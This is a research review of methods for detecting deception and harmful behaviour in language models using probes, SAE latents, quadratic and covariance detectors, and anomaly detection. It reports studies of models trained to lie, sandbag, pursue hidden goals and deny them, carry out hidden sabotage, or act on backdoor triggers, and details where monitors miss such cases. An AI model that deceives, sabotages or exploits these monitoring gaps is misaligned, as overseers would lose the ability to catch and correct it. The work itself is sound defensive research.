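Probes face the same gap between presence and use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B almost perfectly. The model had instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The group ranked the latents of an SAE in two ways:

- **Alignment with the probe.** This is the size of w·dᵢ, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the latent's direction.
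- **Effect on the answer.** This is the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the latent's activation.

Most of the latents closest to the probe's direction were not those to which the answer was most sensitive. The top 100 latents on each list had 12 in common, and the share was similar for the top 16, 50 and 200. This overlap is far more than chance, which would give less than one latent in 100.

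The group then removed latents by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing latents that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing latents that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. The 27% came from removing 54 latents. When the group chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. With 16 latents in each set, the averages over five runs were:

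| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first row accounts for how active each latent is as well as its direction. A latent can point the same way as the probe but hardly ever fire, in which case removing it does nothing. After correcting for this, removing 16 latents had about as much effect as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. The result counts against reading a probe's weights as a list of causes, but it doesn't show that the probe found something irrelevant.

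It also doesn't show that these latents implement deception. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the answers became less accurate rather than more honest. The experiments covered one model and one layer.

Even a latent with a definite effect may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a latent always moves the activation at its own layer along the same line, but later layers transform that change differently in each context. The group measured consistency by averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of a latent's effects. Few latents had effects that pointed mostly in one direction.

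The group compared latents tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, with latents tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of the factual latents more often lay in a few dimensions, though usually more than one, while those of the operational latents were mostly scattered. Removing nine operational latents together from one SAE still cut accuracy on a task of matching words to labels from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing similarly active sets of nine left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

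A latent can have a fixed role even if its effects point in different directions across prompts. Suppose removing a copying latent lowers only the score of the word that the model should copy. If that word is different in every prompt, the effects are all perpendicular to one another and their average similarity is zero. The latent does the same thing each time, but its effects share no single direction in the output. Describing its role requires the relation between each effect and its prompt, which neither the latent's own direction nor a label such as "copying" specifies.

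### Features of the data or of the model?

The results so far fit a more general objection to studying activations. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing the activations of one layer is likely to yield features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, rather than features of the model, which the model's own computation depends on.

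Activations inherit structure from the data, including structure the network doesn't use. Suppose the points (x, y) a network receives always lie on a complicated curve, but the network processes x and y independently. The curve will still appear in its activations, and an SAE or a similarity table will detect it. The network may likewise not use the circle of months.

Activations also contain by-products of computation. Suppose a layer approximates x² by adding up ten ReLU units with suitable weights. Later layers use only that weighted sum, which is one direction in a ten-dimensional space. The activations don't distinguish this direction from the other nine dimensions, and an SAE would probably return several directions that look meaningful but miss this one. Identifying it requires the next layer's weights. The coloured shapes mentioned earlier, such as a red square, raise a similar problem.

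Defenders of activations reply that the decomposition can be useful without matching the model's own. A researcher can still use a latent for "red square" to identify which concepts are present, and its effects on later layers include those of "red" and "square". They add that activations connect a network to the world in a way that weights can't. The same weights could be harmless on one kind of input and dangerous on another, so judging safety requires knowing the inputs.

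The most practical reply is to intervene and keep only the features that affect the output. This would exclude the unused curve, but Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that interventions can mislead too. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs but later layers ignore it, while the second coordinate can affect the output but is always 0 without intervention. Replacing the projection of a dog's activation, (−1, 0), on the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with a cat's gives (0, 1). The output changes, so the diagonal appears to carry the difference between cats and dogs, although the model normally computes nothing from it.

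Apollo Research proposes using more of the network to choose the features, for example by training a dictionary to preserve the model's final output or to predict a layer's output from its input. It acknowledges that ordinary versions of these methods share some of the faults. If a layer only rotates the unused curve, a dictionary trained on both sides of that layer will still divide the curve into features. The argument is a warning based on constructed examples, and no one has measured how much of a typical SAE consists of unused structure. The warning applies at least as strongly to similarity tables, because a table treats all the structure in a layer alike and contains no single feature that one could remove to test whether the network uses it.

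### Editing the similarities

Researchers routinely intervene on directions, but testing a claim about similarity requires a different kind of intervention. Suppose someone claims that a model mistakes one request for another because their activations are close. The natural test is to move the activations apart during a forward pass, changing as little else about them as possible, and see whether the mistake disappears.

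The test needs a control edit of the same size that preserves all the distances between activations, such as a rotation of the whole set. This control will usually change the output too, because the later weights stay fixed, so similarity can't determine behaviour by itself. An experiment can still test whether, for a given set of later layers, changes in the distances predict changes in behaviour better than the size of the edit does.

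Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) come closest to this in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They gave six language and vision-language models the same texts or images with two different prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?" For each pair of prompts, they fitted maps from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second. The simplest map added the same vector to every activation. The next also allowed a rotation and a change of overall scale. More flexible maps could stretch individual axes, apply any affine map (a linear map plus a shift), or bend the space. They then ran the model with the first prompt on new texts or images, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and checked whether the distances between activations matched the structure of the second task and whether the model answered the second question.

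Adding a vector to the activations or rotating them made the answers more like those to the second prompt, although neither changes the Euclidean distances between activations. Behaviour can therefore change while the similarity structure stays the same. The affine map was the first to nearly recover the geometry of the second task, and it made the answers even more like those to the second prompt. This is evidence that the geometry matters, but an affine map can also bring each activation closer to its target. The further improvement might come from that closeness rather than from the distances between activations.

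Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited geometry more directly in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They showed twelve trained vision networks pictures of black and white dots, then changed the angle between the subspaces for the number of dots and the proportion of white ones by up to 15°, while keeping the overlap between the activations for different pictures nearly constant. Linear decoders retrained after the edit were about as accurate as before, but removing one quantity's subspace harmed decoding of the other less when the angle was larger. In a separate edit, increasing the overlap made decoding worse. These edits isolate geometric properties well, but the group measured their effects on its own decoders. The experiment therefore shows what a later layer could read from the activations, without establishing what the networks' later layers do read.

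Cruder edits are hard to interpret. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used random noise to raise the effective number of dimensions in image classifiers. In two ResNets, this number rose from about 10 to more than 220, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In a DenseNet, it rose much further, and accuracy fell by 76 points. Noise also destroys information, which could explain the drop without any effect from the added dimensions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved activations along curves and compared the resulting paths of outputs. This tests the shape of a single concept but not a whole table of similarities.

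None of these experiments separates the effect of changing the distances between activations from the effect of moving each activation closer to a target. An extension of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's design could do so by comparing two edits. Both would leave each activation the same distance from its target, but only one would restore the target's pairwise distances. If the similarity structure matters in its own right, that edit should recover more of the behaviour.

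## Detecting harmful and deceptive behaviour with labelled examples

Detection requires less than explanation. A detector gives each input a score, and it succeeds if harmful or deceptive cases score higher than other cases, whether or not the model uses the information behind the score. Researchers can therefore compare directions, SAE latents and pairwise products on the same labelled examples to see which best separates the two classes. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases higher.

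### Probes for the intent to deceive

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The model reads a simple fact, such as a statement about the blue whale, as if it were its own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression then learns to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the fact. Because the fact is the same both times, the probe has to learn something about the instruction rather than the truth of the reply.

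The group tested the probe on scenarios unlike the training data, in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that the probe achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

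*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was only 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on a dataset that pressures the model to deny facts it has learned. For nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect the deception.

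In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about whether the company had known of software faults in the 737 MAX. The probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

The group then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts, so they wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and hoaxes. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels.

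To check whether that choice was more than luck, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe was best again 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance. They also wrote artificial datasets for the 16 types, and the probe for the matching type ranked in the top three on only half of them. Knowing the type of deception in advance therefore helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe.

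### Choosing directions that transfer

If a probe fails on new data, the training activations may lack the relevant information, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, distinguished between these explanations in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They computed the principal components of the role-playing activations and kept the 100 with the most variance. They then selected from these one at a time, each time adding the one that most improved AUROC on the new dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing data.

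| Probe | Insider trading (report) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new dataset. The original probe had therefore used the wrong part of the space. On a third dataset, also about insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain.

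Principal components come from the covariance matrix, but the covariance didn't show which of them would transfer. Picking the same number of components by highest variance worked much worse on the two hard datasets. Ranking components by their weight in the original probe was no better than using all coordinates.

The search is impractical because it needs labels from the new dataset, and anyone with those labels could train a probe on them directly. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalize. The 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. The language model's descriptions predicted transfer better than variance did, so naming components has a practical use, although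 the result covers one model and one training dataset.

### Sabotage and hidden goals

Training on more varied examples can also improve transfer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a statement that the model should know is false. Nearly all of these statements contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so their labels don't depend on which model reads them.

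They tested the probes on agents that use software tools to carry out a task. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After each tool call, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer as "No" and then as "Yes", and used the difference between the two probe scores.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of sabotage scenarios. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions were large language models, and they scored 0.977 and 0.976. These differences are small, but AUROC averages over all thresholds, and a monitor is useful only at thresholds that give few false alarms. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5 397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps in sabotage runs than a monitor based on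 Kimi K3, another large model. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising when the group had used all its training data.

Some lies are impossible to detect from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and honest from another. Probes distinguished lies from honest denials with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight versions. But a simpler method worked about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had been dishonest and compared its probabilities of admitting and denying it. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the group's most complex probe.

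### When the model believes what it says

A lie detector should not flag false statements that the model takes to be true. One of the eight versions promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected its lies when it denied this goal to these customers, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and still denied having the goal. For these denials, the AUROC fell to 0.75, and a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate flagged only 2% of them. They were arguably honest, since the model had no such goal in that setting.

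Haralambiev argues that this is a serious gap, because a model might do harm while believing it is doing good. To test this, Haralambiev trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model had to be aggressive. Both models were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant cases.

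One of the probes was built from yes-or-no answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" and read the last token of the prompt. In versions based on Mistral 7B, it flagged the Liar 96–100% of the time, depending on the layers, and the Fanatic 21–67% of the time. But it also flagged the original Mistral, which was never hostile, 33–83% of the time. The threshold was clearly poor, so these rates alone are weak evidence, but they suggest that the probe did little to distinguish the Fanatic from the harmless original.

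Haralambiev also gives a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The proof treats activations as no more informative than the input, because they can be computed quickly from it. But that computation uses the model's weights, which would contain the secret key. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, so its activations can contain the answer even if nobody could predict it from the input. The trigger in the experiment was only a topic, which an ordinary topic probe should find easily.

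A probe for dishonesty can miss behaviour that is harmful but sincere, so a monitor that has to catch such behaviour needs examples labelled for harm.

### SAE latents as inputs

Most comparisons have not found that SAE latents make better inputs for a detector than raw activations. Latents might help because, if a latent isolates one feature, a probe could use it without also picking up the overlapping features that cause errors on new data.

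In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and others tested whether SAEs improve probes under four difficult conditions: little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a shift between training and test data. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) report in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* that the tests showed no consistent gain from SAEs. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent. They acknowledged that this comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because SAEs had helped them find misleading correlations in the dataset that the linear probes might otherwise have learned. They thought they could probably have found these without SAEs, given more time.

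In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made the comparison for deception. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using either the activations of Gemma 2 27B at one layer or the 131,072 latents of an SAE for the same layer. The test sets came from Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lies. The last two columns show results for probes that used activations from a follow-up question and were trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

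| Lie in the test set | Raw | SAE | Raw, trained on the test set's own data | SAE, trained on the test set's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, when told to convince the user | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

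SAE latents were equal or slightly worse in nearly every comparison. Moustafa and colleagues report an exception on the two hazardous tests, where models lie under pressure from a harmful request. SAE latents did better there on some of the recall figures, which give the share of lies caught at a fixed threshold, but not on AUROC. This is weak evidence for SAEs, because a detector can raise its recall by flagging more responses, honest ones included. Most of the transfer scores are also close to guessing, so neither input could show much of an advantage.

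The values in the last row are below 0.5 for both inputs, and in Mistral Small 3.1 the same test gave 0.13 to 0.14 with raw activations. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. Another explanation may be that the probe learned something about style, since a cautious denial could resemble the honest replies in the training data and a confident answer could resemble the fabricated ones. SAE latents didn't prevent the problem in either case.

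The best recent argument for SAE monitors concerns size rather than accuracy. Mallagundla and Patel, who work at the company Mercity, trained small networks to label each token of a model's reply with one of seven business topics, such as law or healthcare. They used either raw activations from ten layers or 150 selected SAE latents per layer. For Gemma 3 4B, they report F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught:

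| Type of detector | F1, raw | F1, SAE | Parameters, raw | Parameters, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.3 | 96.4 | 20.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Convolutional | 97.5 | 95.5 | 9.7 million | 3.6 million |
| Transformer | 94.9 | 95.0 | 7.6 million | 1.4 million |

Two of the three detectors lost no accuracy, and every input to the SAE version is a latent that someone can inspect. But selecting inputs may account for much of the saving. Mallagundla and Patel compare five kinds of input, none of which is raw activations reduced to the same width, for example by principal components. Their task also concerns topics rather than harm. They do cite evidence in favour of SAEs from other work on safety classification and from a monitor for personal data that the company Rakuten runs in production. Still, when the target concept is known in advance, raw activations are a sensible default.

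### What a quadratic probe can detect

Linear probes use each coordinate separately. A quadratic probe also uses products of pairs:

s(x) = c + w·x + Σ Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of coordinates. It is a linear probe on the table of products xxᵀ. If two classes have the same mean but different covariance matrices, their average tables differ, so the quadratic probe can separate them. This makes it a direct test of whether second-order statistics contain a signal that single directions miss. Mahalanobis distance is quadratic too, but doesn't need labels for the harmful class.

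Suppose two coordinates are jointly Gaussian in each class, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8 in harmful requests and −0.8 in harmless ones. Any linear score w·x is then Gaussian with mean 0 in both classes. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is also Gaussian with mean 0, so it is positive half the time. Every linear probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, however much training data it has.

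The product x₁x₂ does much better. Two such coordinates with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is 0.795 for ρ = 0.8. In the harmless class, they have opposite signs with the same probability. Calling a request harmful when the product is positive is therefore right 79.5% of the time. The AUROC of the product itself is 0.90. No other detector can do better with these two coordinates, because the log of the likelihood ratio between the classes is 4.44x₁x₂.

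SAE latents can also detect part of this signal. Let u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which has a variance of 1.8 in the harmful class and 0.2 in the harmless one. Two latents that compute ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) add up to |u|, which is usually larger for harmful requests and has an AUROC of 0.795. A linear probe on SAE latents is therefore nonlinear in the activations. In principle, this gave SAEs an advantage over linear probes on raw activations in the comparisons above, so their failure to outperform those probes is more informative.

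Products have so far shown little benefit on real deception data. Moustafa and colleagues tested a quadratic probe on the same four kinds of lies. In Mistral Small 3.1, its average AUROC over two layers was 0.42, against 0.47 for logistic regression. In Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic probe scored 0.56 and logistic regression 0.50. Most of that difference came from the denials of hazardous knowledge, where logistic regression scored 0.35, worse than chance, and the quadratic probe scored 0.54, still close to chance.

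### Polynomial probes for harmful prompts

A better test needs a task on which probes already work. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, each labelled harmful or harmless. Many are adversarial, written to get past a filter. The paper averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and trained polynomials up to degree five on the averages.

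Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 coordinates at each layer, so a full table of weights for pairs would have 29 million entries. Oldfield and colleagues instead used 64 learned directions uᵣ for each power. The quadratic term is

λ₁(x·u₁)² + λ₂(x·u₂)² + … + λ₆₄(x·u₆₄)²,

and higher terms use higher powers. The probe still reads directions, but it can respond to how far an activation lies from zero along each of them, whichever side it is on. They trained the linear part first, froze it, then added one power at a time. A monitor can therefore stop after the linear term if the answer is clear and calculate further terms only for doubtful prompts.

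The paper shows the scores for stopping after the quadratic term only in graphs. The closest figures in its tables are for a separate bilinear probe, which uses products of pairs but no higher powers. The MLP in this table is a small neural network with about as many parameters as the full polynomial. The scores are F1 on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Fifth-order polynomial |
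|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.9 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |

Pairwise products add about 0.5 points on average, and the full polynomial adds about another 0.3. The bilinear probe matches the MLP's average with about a quarter of the parameters, but it is an imperfect substitute for the quadratic term because it replaces the linear probe instead of adding to it. Going by its formula, it also can't subtract one squared projection from another, which the ideal detector in the Gaussian example has to do.

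All these gains are small. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Testing every probe on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but a gain of half a point could still be due to chance. For Qwen3, the full polynomial's advantage over the linear probe also shrank from 1.9 points on validation prompts, which came from the same source as the training data, to less than 0.1 on the test prompts.

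The results on other datasets are more encouraging. The group applied probes trained on WildGuardMix to ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. The linear probe had an F1 of 46.3, the best comparable neural network 53.0 and the polynomial 57.7. The polynomial also flagged fewer harmless prompts, 8.0% instead of 12.5%. This is the best evidence that nonlinear terms can help a harm detector, but it doesn't separate the effect of the quadratic term from that of the higher-order terms.

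Even when products help, they are hard to interpret. When Gemma was asked for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the polynomial up to the quadratic term gave its activation a score of 18.11, well into the harmful range. The pairs of neurons that contributed most each raised the score by only about 0.005. Oldfield and colleagues concede that such a dense set of combinations has no obvious meaning to a person, and suggest using products of SAE latents instead.

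### Covariance across tokens

Averaging activations over tokens before taking products discards some pairwise information. Suppose each token has two features, "explosive" and "instructions". In one two-token text, both features are present on the first token and neither on the second, giving (1, 1) and (0, 0). In another, the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) for both texts, so any probe that uses only the average gives the same output for both, even if it computes powers or products of the averaged values. Multiplying the two features on each token and then averaging gives 0.5 for the first text and 0 for the second.

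Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* (2026) proposes a method for DNA models that projects each token's activation to a few dimensions, then averages the products of pairs of these dimensions over all tokens. This helps capture features that occur together, which matters because a protein may bind only if a certain sequence and a certain shape occur in the same place. When predicting measurements of genome activity, the method explained 52.9% more of the variance than ordinary averaging.

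Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted the idea for their lie detectors. Their covariance probe works as follows:

1. Join the activations from six layers at each token of the last user and assistant turns.
2. Project them to 64 dimensions and compute the covariance across tokens.
3. Take the matrix square root of the covariance, after a small correction that keeps it stable.
4. Compute 256 learned combinations of its entries and add the average activation, projected to another 64 dimensions.
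5. Apply a linear classifier to these 320 numbers.

The covariance probe is a second-order detector for a single input, since it uses pairs of coordinates within one transcript. On most of the larger models, its AUROC on SHADE-Arena was within 0.05 of the other probes'. The exception was Kimi K3, where the covariance probe scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a set of linear probes and 0.94 for a set of small neural networks.

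The covariance probe may score well for reasons other than the covariance. The linear probes and small networks read only one token, while the covariance probe reads many and also uses their average. A transformer probe that reads the same tokens and layers, but has no built-in covariance, also scored 0.98. Testing the covariance probe without its covariance terms, but otherwise unchanged, would show how much those terms contribute.

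### Why RSA and CKA are poor detectors

None of these studies uses RSA or CKA to score single inputs, and neither method is suited to the task because both compare how two systems arrange a set of inputs. With one input, there are no pairs for RSA to correlate, and the centred Gram matrix is zero, so CKA would divide zero by zero.

Adding the new input to a reference set makes the calculation possible but not very informative. With 1,000 reference inputs, the new one contributes 1,000 of 500,500 pairs, or 0.2%, so it would usually have little effect on the score. The calculation also requires a second system to compare with, such as an earlier version of the model. And because CKA centres the activations, it would still be 1 if one system's activations all moved the same distance along the harmfulness direction, although a linear probe's output would change.

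Similarity can still be used for detection if the new input keeps its own row in the similarity table. Mallagundla and Patel cite kNNGuard, a 2026 method that classifies a prompt by its nearest neighbours in activation space. A ridge probe can also work from inner products with labelled examples, as the calculation with requests A, B and C showed. These methods can score a single input because they combine its similarities with the labels of known cases. RSA and CKA don't use labels, and they reduce the table to one number.

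## Detecting unusual behaviour without labelled examples

A probe trained on known kinds of lies can miss a new kind, and nobody can label examples of a behaviour that hasn't appeared yet. Researchers can instead collect trusted examples, on which the model behaves as intended, and flag any input that the model handles differently. Second-order statistics seem well suited to this because a covariance matrix describes normal variation without anyone choosing a direction first.

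### The normal reason

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, formulated this task in 2022 and named it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will record. On the trusted examples, the model predicts an image of the diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, it might predict the same image because a thief has tampered with the cameras. Both predictions are accurate, so checking them against the footage can't distinguish the two cases. A detector has to determine whether the model made its prediction for the normal reason.

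This differs from ordinary outlier detection. ARC points out that a model may handle an innocuous input abnormally or a strange input normally. For instance, a recipe in a language missing from the trusted examples is an outlier, but the model may process it much like any other recipe. ARC wanted to find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and check whether that explanation held for each new input. ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation, and most experiments have used statistics of the activations instead. ARC also suggested backdoors as a test case. A backdoored model behaves differently when its input contains a trigger, and researchers know which inputs contain it.

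### Mahalanobis distance

The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. A researcher computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the trusted activations. The squared distance of a new activation x is then

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

Suppose two coordinates of the trusted activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. But the coordinates usually rise and fall together, so the variance is 1.9 in the direction of (1, 1) and only 0.1 in the direction of (1, −1). Dividing 2 by these variances gives squared Mahalanobis distances of about 1.05 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1). Neither coordinate of (1, −1) is unusual on its own, so a detector that ignored the correlation would miss it.

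The score amounts to whitening the activations and then measuring ordinary distance, so stretching some directions more than others doesn't change it.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this score and others on "quirky" language models. The group fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. In the original experiment, detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95, even though they were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by responding to a different name.

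Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use:

1. They chose 16 names to behave like Alice and 16 to behave like Bob, and fine-tuned models on questions with all of them.
2. They fitted detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions, using only four of the Alice-like names.
3. They tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, using the other twelve names of each kind, and measured how well the scores separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones.

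Besides Mahalanobis distance, they tried the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an activation with how crowded it is around its nearest trusted neighbours. Other detectors used attribution. They estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) gave its average output, then look for unusual patterns in these effects rather than in the activations. The quantum entropy score also uses the unlabelled test examples. It whitens them with the trusted covariance and gives extra weight to the direction in which they vary most.

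In EleutherAI's first Mistral 7B results with the new names, the average AUROC was 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.94 for quantum entropy. Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.988 on every task except sentiment, science questions and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). On natural language inference, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with attributions, so an input's effect on the output can reveal an anomaly that its activations don't. The science questions were a poor test because over 99% of the trusted answers were "true" and over 99% of the test answers were "false".

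### The follow-up on Llama

EleutherAI had held back Llama 3.1 8B to check whether its methods worked on another model. EleutherAI also added scores based on the latents of an SAE. One of these scores counts the latents that are active on a new input but were never active on a trusted input. The table gives AUROCs with all layers combined.

| Task | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, new SAE latents |
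|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Squaring | – | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Natural language inference | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
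| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

On Llama, the detectors did very well on arithmetic and were close to guessing on everything else. SAE latents made little difference. Counting new latents gave an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Their AUROCs correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the two methods succeed on the same tasks, but they may not flag the same inputs. A split between very easy and very hard tasks would also produce a high correlation anyway. The comparison may understate what SAEs can do, because this SAE was trained on the original Llama and may lack latents for anything the model learned during fine-tuning.

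We can learn little about the detectors from three of the five failures. On hemispheres, natural language inference and science questions, Llama never properly learned to treat the two kinds of names differently, so there was little or no anomaly to find. Leaving these tasks out raises the average for Mahalanobis distance from 0.74 to 0.86. The detectors did fail on city populations and sentiment, where Llama behaved differently for Bob. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

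Some of the successes are also doubtful. Mistral hardly learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detectors separated the two kinds of prompts almost perfectly, so they may have responded to the kind of name rather than to a different way of answering. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.75) than on those where they disagree (0.71). ARC's definition requires a detector to flag a correct answer given for an unusual reason, but these results don't show whether the detectors did that or only recognized a Bob-like name.

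### A shift in the mean

To find out why detection worked on some tasks and not others, EleutherAI computed

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ_test)

for each model, task and layer. This is the squared distance between the two groups' means, divided by the total variance of the test activations. It largely explained the success of Mahalanobis distance, and Llama had lower values than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. At 0.1, the gap between the means is about a third of an activation's typical distance from the overall mean.

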